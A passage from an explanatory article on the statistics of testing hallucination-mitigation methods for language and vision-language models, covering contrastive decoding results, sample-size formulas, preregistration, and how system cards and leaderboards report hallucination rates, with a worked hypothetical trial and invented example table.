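The captions test compares sampled contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, so it doesn't show whether contrastive decoding helps when both methods are greedy. Yin and colleagues made that comparison on LLaVA captions and found hallucinated objects in 21.6% of captions without VCD and 25.4% with it. They give no confidence interval, so the increase is weak evidence that VCD makes hallucination worse.

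### Sampling variance and sampling mode

These gains come from filtering, which changes how the model samples and so shifts its expected hallucination rate, whereas two runs of an unchanged model differ by chance. Collecting more answers averages out the chance differences, which makes the shift easier to detect.

Suppose each of the 200 questions in the example benchmark has one right and one wrong single-token answer, and someone applies only the filter, with β = 0.1. On the 100 easy questions, the wrong answer has a probability of 5%, so the filter removes it. On the other 100, both answers are probable enough that the filter keeps them. The expected number of hallucinations falls from 71 (35.5%) to 66 (33.0%).

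With one answer per question, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a test would usually miss this 2.5-point reduction. With ten answers per question, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and about two trials in three would find a significant reduction. Re-running the baseline wouldn't expose the problem either, because both runs would sample in the same way. The researcher needs a baseline that is equally free of randomness, such as greedy decoding or sampling with the filter alone.

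Each part of POPE's COCO section has 3,000 questions, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.7 points. VCD's 4.2-point gain over ordinary sampling would easily pass a significance test.

The reduction is also real for anyone who previously sampled at temperature 1, so it is not a measurement error. But contrastive decoding requires extra computation for the distorted run, while greedy decoding or a lower temperature requires none. How much a method gains from less random sampling also depends on the model. On the COCO questions, Yin and colleagues found that greedy decoding beat sampling by about 3.5 points for LLaVA but by only 0.8 to 1.7 points for QwenVL.

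### Contrast without the filter

Removing the filter tests more directly whether the contrast itself helps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONCOR* with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each asking which of five objects was in an image. They also tested AvisC, a method whose distorted run keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

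| | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

ICD, SID and AvisC corrected more answers than they broke, by a margin far larger than a plain re-run could explain. This counts against the claim that contrastive decoding never provides useful information about the image. VCD made the model slightly worse, as it did in most of the other tests that lacked a sampled baseline, which would make VCD look better.

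Some of the improvement could still come from reduced randomness. If the distorted run gives all five options the same score, subtracting it doesn't change their order, but the factor of 1 + α doubles the gaps between them, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Chen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so this effect was possible, but they report that the main differences between the methods held under other ways of choosing the option.

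The benefits didn't carry over reliably to other models or tasks. ICD lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 47.2% to 41.7%. On a test of image descriptions, SID reduced the share of LLaVA responses with a hallucination from 46.4% to 39.0%, but AvisC, the best method on the multiple-choice questions, raised it to 48.0%.

Accuracy can also hide a rise in hallucination. On POPE, Chen and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with VCD (83.14%) as without it (83.12%). But with VCD, the model answered "Yes" to 10.4% of the questions about absent objects, up from 8.1%. Accuracy barely changed because the model also missed fewer of the objects that were present.

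### Effects too large to be noise

Neither answer noise nor a sampled baseline can explain the effects of some prompting changes. Sun's study used greedy decoding as its baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, raised Llama-3-8B's score on HaluEval from 36.6% to 56.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 39.0% to 68.5%. On the general knowledge test TriviaQA, the gains were 5.6 and 16.0 points.

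The study gives no confidence intervals for these gains. HaluEval had 500 questions, but 68.5% of 500 isn't a whole number, so some scores may come from a smaller sample. Even with only 200 questions and no pairing, a gain of 19.4 points would be about four standard errors. The 5.6-point gain on TriviaQA is less certain, at about two standard errors without pairing.

Chain-of-thought also raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 12.0 points, but on the same 200-question test where self-critique gained 12.5. The self-critique gain shrank to 3.1 points on the full benchmark, and the chain-of-thought gain might shrink too. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 76.1% to 75.5%.

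Longer answers don't seem to explain the gain. When prompted to think briefly and reply in one or two sentences, Llama scored 14 points higher on TruthfulQA than with greedy decoding, and its answers were less than half as long.

Changes in the input can have even larger effects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Color Is the Text?*, showed 16 models a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue, and put the question "What color is the text?" either in the prompt or in the image. On 200 difficult examples, Gemma-3-12B named the printed word instead of its colour 10.0% of the time with the question in the prompt and 78.5% with the question in the image. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 13.5% to 25.0%, a difference of about three standard errors. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 8.0% to 14.0%, which could be chance, but the rate rose for all 16 models.

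To test whether models were following the printed words, Zhao and colleagues kept each model's answers, shuffled the words among the images 5,000 times, and measured how often the answers matched the shuffled words. They repeated this for 64 combinations of model, difficulty and question placement. If the words had no influence, 64 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, 56 of the 64 results remained significant.

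They also tried to mitigate the problem with a prompt that warned Qwen3-VL-8B about the conflict. This reduced the rate of reading out the printed word from 44.5% to 4.0%, a relative reduction of 91% and far more than chance would explain with 200 examples. But the warning mostly replaced one kind of wrong answer with another. The share of other wrong answers rose from 55.0% to 93.0%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%. Exact colour names such as "denim" made the task unusually hard.

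Another method, which covers the words with blocks of their own colour and compares the model's two answers, had smaller effects. It lowered the rate from 36.5% to 31.5% for Gemma-3-4B and from 66.0% to 62.5% for InternVL3.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemma's rate without mitigation is 43.5% under what appear to be the same conditions. Two measurements of the unchanged model therefore differ by 7 points, more than the method's apparent benefit for either model.

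## Designing and reporting a trial of a mitigation method

A hypothetical help service uses a language model to answer customers' short factual questions. The model hallucinates in 35.5% of its answers, the same rate as the model in the example benchmark. An engineer proposes instructing the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, and the team plans a trial to test whether this works.

### What to decide before the test

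The team first decides which hallucination rate it wants to measure. The help service samples its answers at temperature 1, so the trial uses the same setting in both conditions, or arms. With some models, the team can't choose the temperature. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before answering, and Anthropic tells users to leave out the temperature and related settings. A trial of that model can report only the version, the date and the level of reasoning effort.

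The questions are a random sample of those customers asked last month, so the result will apply to similar questions but may not hold for medical or legal ones.

The team also commits to one primary outcome, the share of all answers that the grader marks as false. Otherwise, it could look at false answers, correct answers, length and several combined scores, and report whichever improved most.

Next, the team chooses 3 percentage points as the smallest reduction that would justify the change, because the instruction will also stop the model from answering some questions it would have got right. Anyone who sets this threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just below the measured reduction.

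The engineer tunes the wording on 100 separate questions and then freezes it. If the model answers each question several times in both arms, the engineer can also use the answers to estimate the variances needed to plan the trial's size.

### How many questions and answers

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions, n, in a paired comparison:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ²

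Here, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The smallest reduction that matters is δ. In each arm, σ² is the answer variance and K is the number of answers per question. Finally, ω² is the variance of the true difference, pA − pB, across questions.

The answer variance on the example benchmark is 0.117 (0.1168 before rounding), and the team assumes that it is the same in both arms. For ω² it assumes 0.01. A method would have that variance if it lowered p by 0.36 on about one question in twelve and did nothing on the rest, which is an average reduction of 3 points. With one answer per question in each arm, the formula gives:

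n = 7.85 × (0.01 + 0.1168 + 0.1168) / 0.03² ≈ 2,120

With ten answers, the two answer variances shrink to 0.0117 each, and n falls to about 290.

| Answers per question in each arm | Questions | Answers to generate and grade, both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,120 | 4,240 |
| 3 | 770 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 490 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 290 | 5,800 |

Asking each question once needs the fewest model calls but seven times as many questions as asking each one ten times. The calls are cheap either way. At the prices TecAdmin lists for Claude Fable 5.2, an answer with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 4.4 cents, so the calls would cost roughly $190 with one answer per question and $255 with ten.

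People's time costs more. If a person takes a minute to grade an answer, the ten-answer design needs 26 more hours of grading. If it takes ten minutes to find a question and check its correct answer, the one-answer design needs about 305 more hours of that work. The team therefore chooses 290 questions with ten answers each. A team that already has thousands of checked questions should choose one answer per question.

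The number of questions needed depends more heavily on the guess about ω² in the ten-answer design. If ω² were 0.05, the one-answer design would need about 2,470 questions, 16% more, but the ten-answer design would need 640, more than twice as many. Questions that are related to one another also raise the number required, and Miller gives variance formulas that account for these clusters.

An imperfect grader further increases the number of questions the trial needs. With the grader described earlier (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity), a true reduction of 3 points would appear as 2.25 points. If the grader's errors on different answers are independent, the trial would need about 4,840 questions with one answer each, or 560 with ten answers each.

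When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √[(ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / n]

For 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect is 9.8 points with one answer per question and 3.6 points with ten, so the example benchmark is too small for this trial. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions and a larger ω² of 1/9, sampling ten answers instead of one reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with no answer noise. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That is sensible for a general benchmark, which has to compare models that differ on many questions, but a trial of a small change to one model can use fewer.

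### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated document that records the plan before the results exist. It guards against p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that language models add many choices to try, including the prompt, the temperature and the output format. Re-running the published configuration may not reveal the problem, because it may well give the same result.

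Ordinary preregistration works because the data doesn't exist yet, but a researcher can query a released model privately at any time. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In their sample of releases, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day was no more likely to be lower than the first. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Of 44 such successes, 32 (73%) failed on the next model. In the other task, models tried to spot AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, and 17 of 23 successes (74%) failed on the next model.

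Luck could explain much of the food-log result. If every judgement were a coin toss, a configuration would score at least 53% in 31% of tests without any manipulation, and it would fall short of 53% in 69% of repeats. The protocol protects against this kind of luck, but a new run of the old model on new questions might too.

For a mitigation trial, new questions are usually a better choice than a new model. The help service wants to know whether the instruction works on the model it uses now, and testing on the next model would not show that. The team can register its plan before drawing the 290 questions from the service's records.

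Thomas and colleagues also provide a template, most of which suits a hallucination trial. Researchers using it specify the exact prompts and sampling settings, the outcome as a formula, the statistical test, the number of items, and a rule for unusable outputs. Thomas and colleagues retry an unusable output once and drop it if the retry also fails. Dropping outputs is risky in a mitigation trial because a method that produces more garbled answers would have more of its answers left out of the count. The team instead keeps unusable answers as a separate category.

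### Treating both arms alike

Pillai (2026) tested GROUND, a system that turns business questions into database queries. It gives the model a company's approved definitions and its rules on who may see which data. Software then checks each query, and the model may revise a failed one up to three times. On 100 questions, the share with any measured hallucination was 79% for a model that saw only the structure of the database, 40% for one that also had the approved definitions, and zero for GROUND.

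In later tests with four models, Pillai ran GROUND three times but each baseline only once. Unequal repetition doesn't bias the average difference, but for a total of four answers per question, a split of three and one gives that difference a third more variance from answer sampling than a split of two and two. A single run also can't show how much the baseline varies between runs. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, GPT-5.2 answered 60% correctly with GROUND, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 61% in the single baseline runs. Those figures don't show whether GROUND changed accuracy.

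One of GROUND's own results also changed when the test was repeated. In a single run with Claude Opus 4.8, it returned the correct values for all 40 questions about vehicle safety. In three later runs with the same model and questions, it scored 97.1%.

GROUND had no data-access violations, while the model with approved definitions had a rate of 35%, a difference far too large to be chance. But only GROUND's prompt included the access rules, and a model can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't seen. Pillai credits the checking and revising, yet GROUND revised its answer on only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query. The fuller prompt therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. A baseline with the same prompt and no revisions would have separated the two effects.

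The scoring software also reuses the checks that GROUND applies to its own queries, so a flaw in a check would cause both to miss the same errors. Pillai addressed this on the vehicle-safety questions by writing the correct queries by hand. GROUND's accuracy on those questions was 100% in the first run, compared with 68% for the best baseline. This is good independent evidence that GROUND produces better answers, but the hallucination rates still depend on the shared checks.

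*Toward Epistemic Stability* has the opposite weakness of collecting many answers to very few questions. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five prompting methods for industrial tasks and ran each method 100 times on one fixed prompt. The same model wrote the answers and judged them. The method that supplied structured data about the equipment beat an ordinary prompt in all 100 comparisons, but every comparison used the same task (n = 1), so the result does not show how the method would do on a second task.

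Freeman and colleagues then revised four of the methods and tried each ten times. The method that had won 34% of its comparisons now won 8 of 10 (80%). The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 49% to 94%, so the revision probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

In the help-service trial, each arm answers every question ten times. To guard against drift, software sends each question to the two arms within minutes of each other, in random order, and spreads the ten repeats over several days. The repeated baseline answers also serve as a null re-run, which therefore needs no extra requests.

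The grader should not know which arm an answer came from, so the team removes the labels and shuffles the answers. This doesn't fully hide the arm if the instruction changes the model's style, for example by adding "as far as I know". To check for bias, people grade a sample of answers from both arms.

That sample has to be large. Detecting a fall in the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, as in the earlier example, with 80% power takes about 290 hallucinated answers from each arm. To find that many, people would have to grade about 820 of the 2,900 answers in each arm. If the team can't grade that many, it should report the result as a reduction in what this grader marks as false.

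### Several methods, early looks and claims of no difference

Each instruction the team tests adds another chance of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. Tests that share a baseline aren't independent, but the chance is still well above 5%.

When a trial tests several mitigation methods, Holm's correction limits the chance of one or more false positives to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, then 0.05/2 = 0.025 and 0.05. At the first failure the procedure stops, and none of the remaining results count as significant. If the four p-values are 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.30, only the first mitigation method passes, because 0.020 is above 0.0167. Without the correction, three would have counted as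 significant.

To keep 80% power at the strictest of these thresholds, the trial needs 42% more questions, or about 410 in total, with ten answers each. It takes less work to choose the best instruction on the tuning questions and test only that one.

The team may want to stop early if the instruction works very well. It can use the O'Brien-Fleming test, a common sequential test for a fixed number of looks at the data, instead of an anytime-valid test. A trial with one look halfway can stop there if the difference exceeds 2.80 standard errors. Otherwise it continues, and the final threshold is 1.98 instead of 1.96. These thresholds keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

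After 145 questions, the standard error would be 1.5 points, so the trial would stop early only if the measured reduction exceeded 4.2 points. If the true reduction is 3 points, that would happen about one time in five. Every trial that stopped early would then overestimate the reduction, so the report should state beside the estimate that the trial stopped early. The questions also have to be in random order, or the first half might be easier than the second.

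A non-significant result doesn't show that a method has no effect. To claim that, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which compares an equivalence bound like Kaplan's with a threshold fixed in advance. Here the 90% confidence interval has to lie between −3 and +3 points. In the planned trial, the interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the measured difference, so the measured difference would have to be within about 1.2 points of zero. A method with no average effect would pass about 75% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 320 questions.

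With 200 questions answered once each, the interval is too wide for any result to establish equivalence, so the data could not support a claim of "no difference."

### Refusals, length and correct answers

Since refusals alone can lower the hallucination rate, a paper should report the shares of correct answers and refusals beside it.

When GROUND was used with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on the difficult questions, the share of questions with invented business measures fell from 70% to 4%, and correct refusals rose from 12% to 71%. But the share of correct results also fell, from 32% to 25%. Pillai publishes all of these figures and also reports that, in the main test, GROUND used five times as many tokens as the simplest baseline and took 1.3 times as long. Readers can therefore decide whether fewer invented measures are worth fewer correct results, though the fall in accuracy could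 be noise because there were so few questions and only one baseline run.

A change in how often a model refuses can also move the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the same direction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. A reader who saw only one of the two counts would mistake this small decline for either a clear regression or an improvement.

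Shorter answers, like shorter image captions, can lower the share that contain an error. If the rate is instead the share of claims that are wrong, a model can lower it by adding safe, obvious statements. Reporting the average length and number of claims per answer makes either change visible.

### What developers and leaderboards publish

Developers publish hallucination results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI showed the rates in a chart and gave no figures in the text.

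If the measures were independent, all six would increase by chance about one time in 64. But they may share questions or answers, which would make the pattern less convincing. The new version's answers were 12% shorter on OpenAI's health test, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the extra errors.

The same document gives more information about a mental health test, on which the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7, including a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the fall is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, even without pairing, so it is probably real. Readers can't do this calculation for the factual errors without the figures behind the chart.

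Anthropic's cards also treat uncertainty unevenly. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a small drop on an election test as "within the margin of error". The summary of the June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, without giving a number or margin. Anthropic may have good evidence for this claim, but readers of the summary can't tell whether the improvement was 3 points or 30.

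Some results include refusals. On a multilingual knowledge test, Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. If every other answer was correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer. Anthropic had also made its test of false premises harder, so the new scores on that test can't be compared with those in earlier cards, according to the same summary.

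OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes its hallucination section to cases that users had flagged. These cases show problems that real users noticed, but they are a selected sample, so regression to the mean will favour a new model unless the old one answers the same questions again. Even then, the old model was unusually weak on these questions, so the improvement will probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

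Leaderboards that omit settings are hard to check. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The minimum is a good idea because it excludes models that avoid errors mainly by refusing. But in the Artificial Analysis figures given earlier, the 4% rate belonged to Gemini 4 Argon, and Carbon's was 11%. Voss may have confused the two models, or the figures may come from different reasoning settings. Reporting the date, model version and reasoning setting with each figure would make such conflicts easy to resolve.

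### A model results table

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses with each score, and reporting the difference between the arms, its confidence interval and the correlation between the arms. The table does this with invented results for the help-service trial.

| | Baseline | With the instruction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (primary outcome) | 35.5% (2.1) | 30.9% (2.1) | −4.6 points (−6.7 to −2.5) |
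| Correct | 58.0% (2.2) | 56.9% (2.2) | −1.1 points (−3.3 to 1.1) |
| Declined | 6.5% (1.0) | 12.2% (1.3) | +5.7 points (4.1 to 7.3) |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempted answers | 38.0% | 35.2% | −2.8 points (−5.1 to −0.5) |
| Average length | 46 words | 41 words | −5 words (−6 to −4) |

*290 questions, ten answers per question in each arm, temperature 1, one model call per answer, no unusable answers. The correlation between the arms on the primary outcome is 0.87.*

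The instruction lowered the hallucination rate, but the interval includes reductions slightly smaller than the 3 points the team wanted. All of the net reduction came from refusals, since the share of correct answers didn't rise. However, the extra refusals fell disproportionately on questions the model would otherwise have hallucinated on. If the model had declined the same number of extra questions at random, the hallucination rate would have fallen by only about 2.2 points.

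The paper should also report the following details, which complement Sun's checklist:

1. The model version, the dates of the runs, the sampling or reasoning settings, and the full prompts for both arms.
2. Where the questions came from, how many there were, whether any were related, and which questions the researchers used for tuning.
3. The number of answers per question and model calls per answer in each arm.
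4. Who or what graded the answers, whether the grader knew the arm, and how often it disagreed with people in each arm.
5. The registered plan, including the smallest reduction that matters and any rule for stopping early, with every departure from it.
6. Every method and setting that the researchers ran on the test questions, including those that failed.
7. The individual marks for each question, so that others can repeat the paired analysis.
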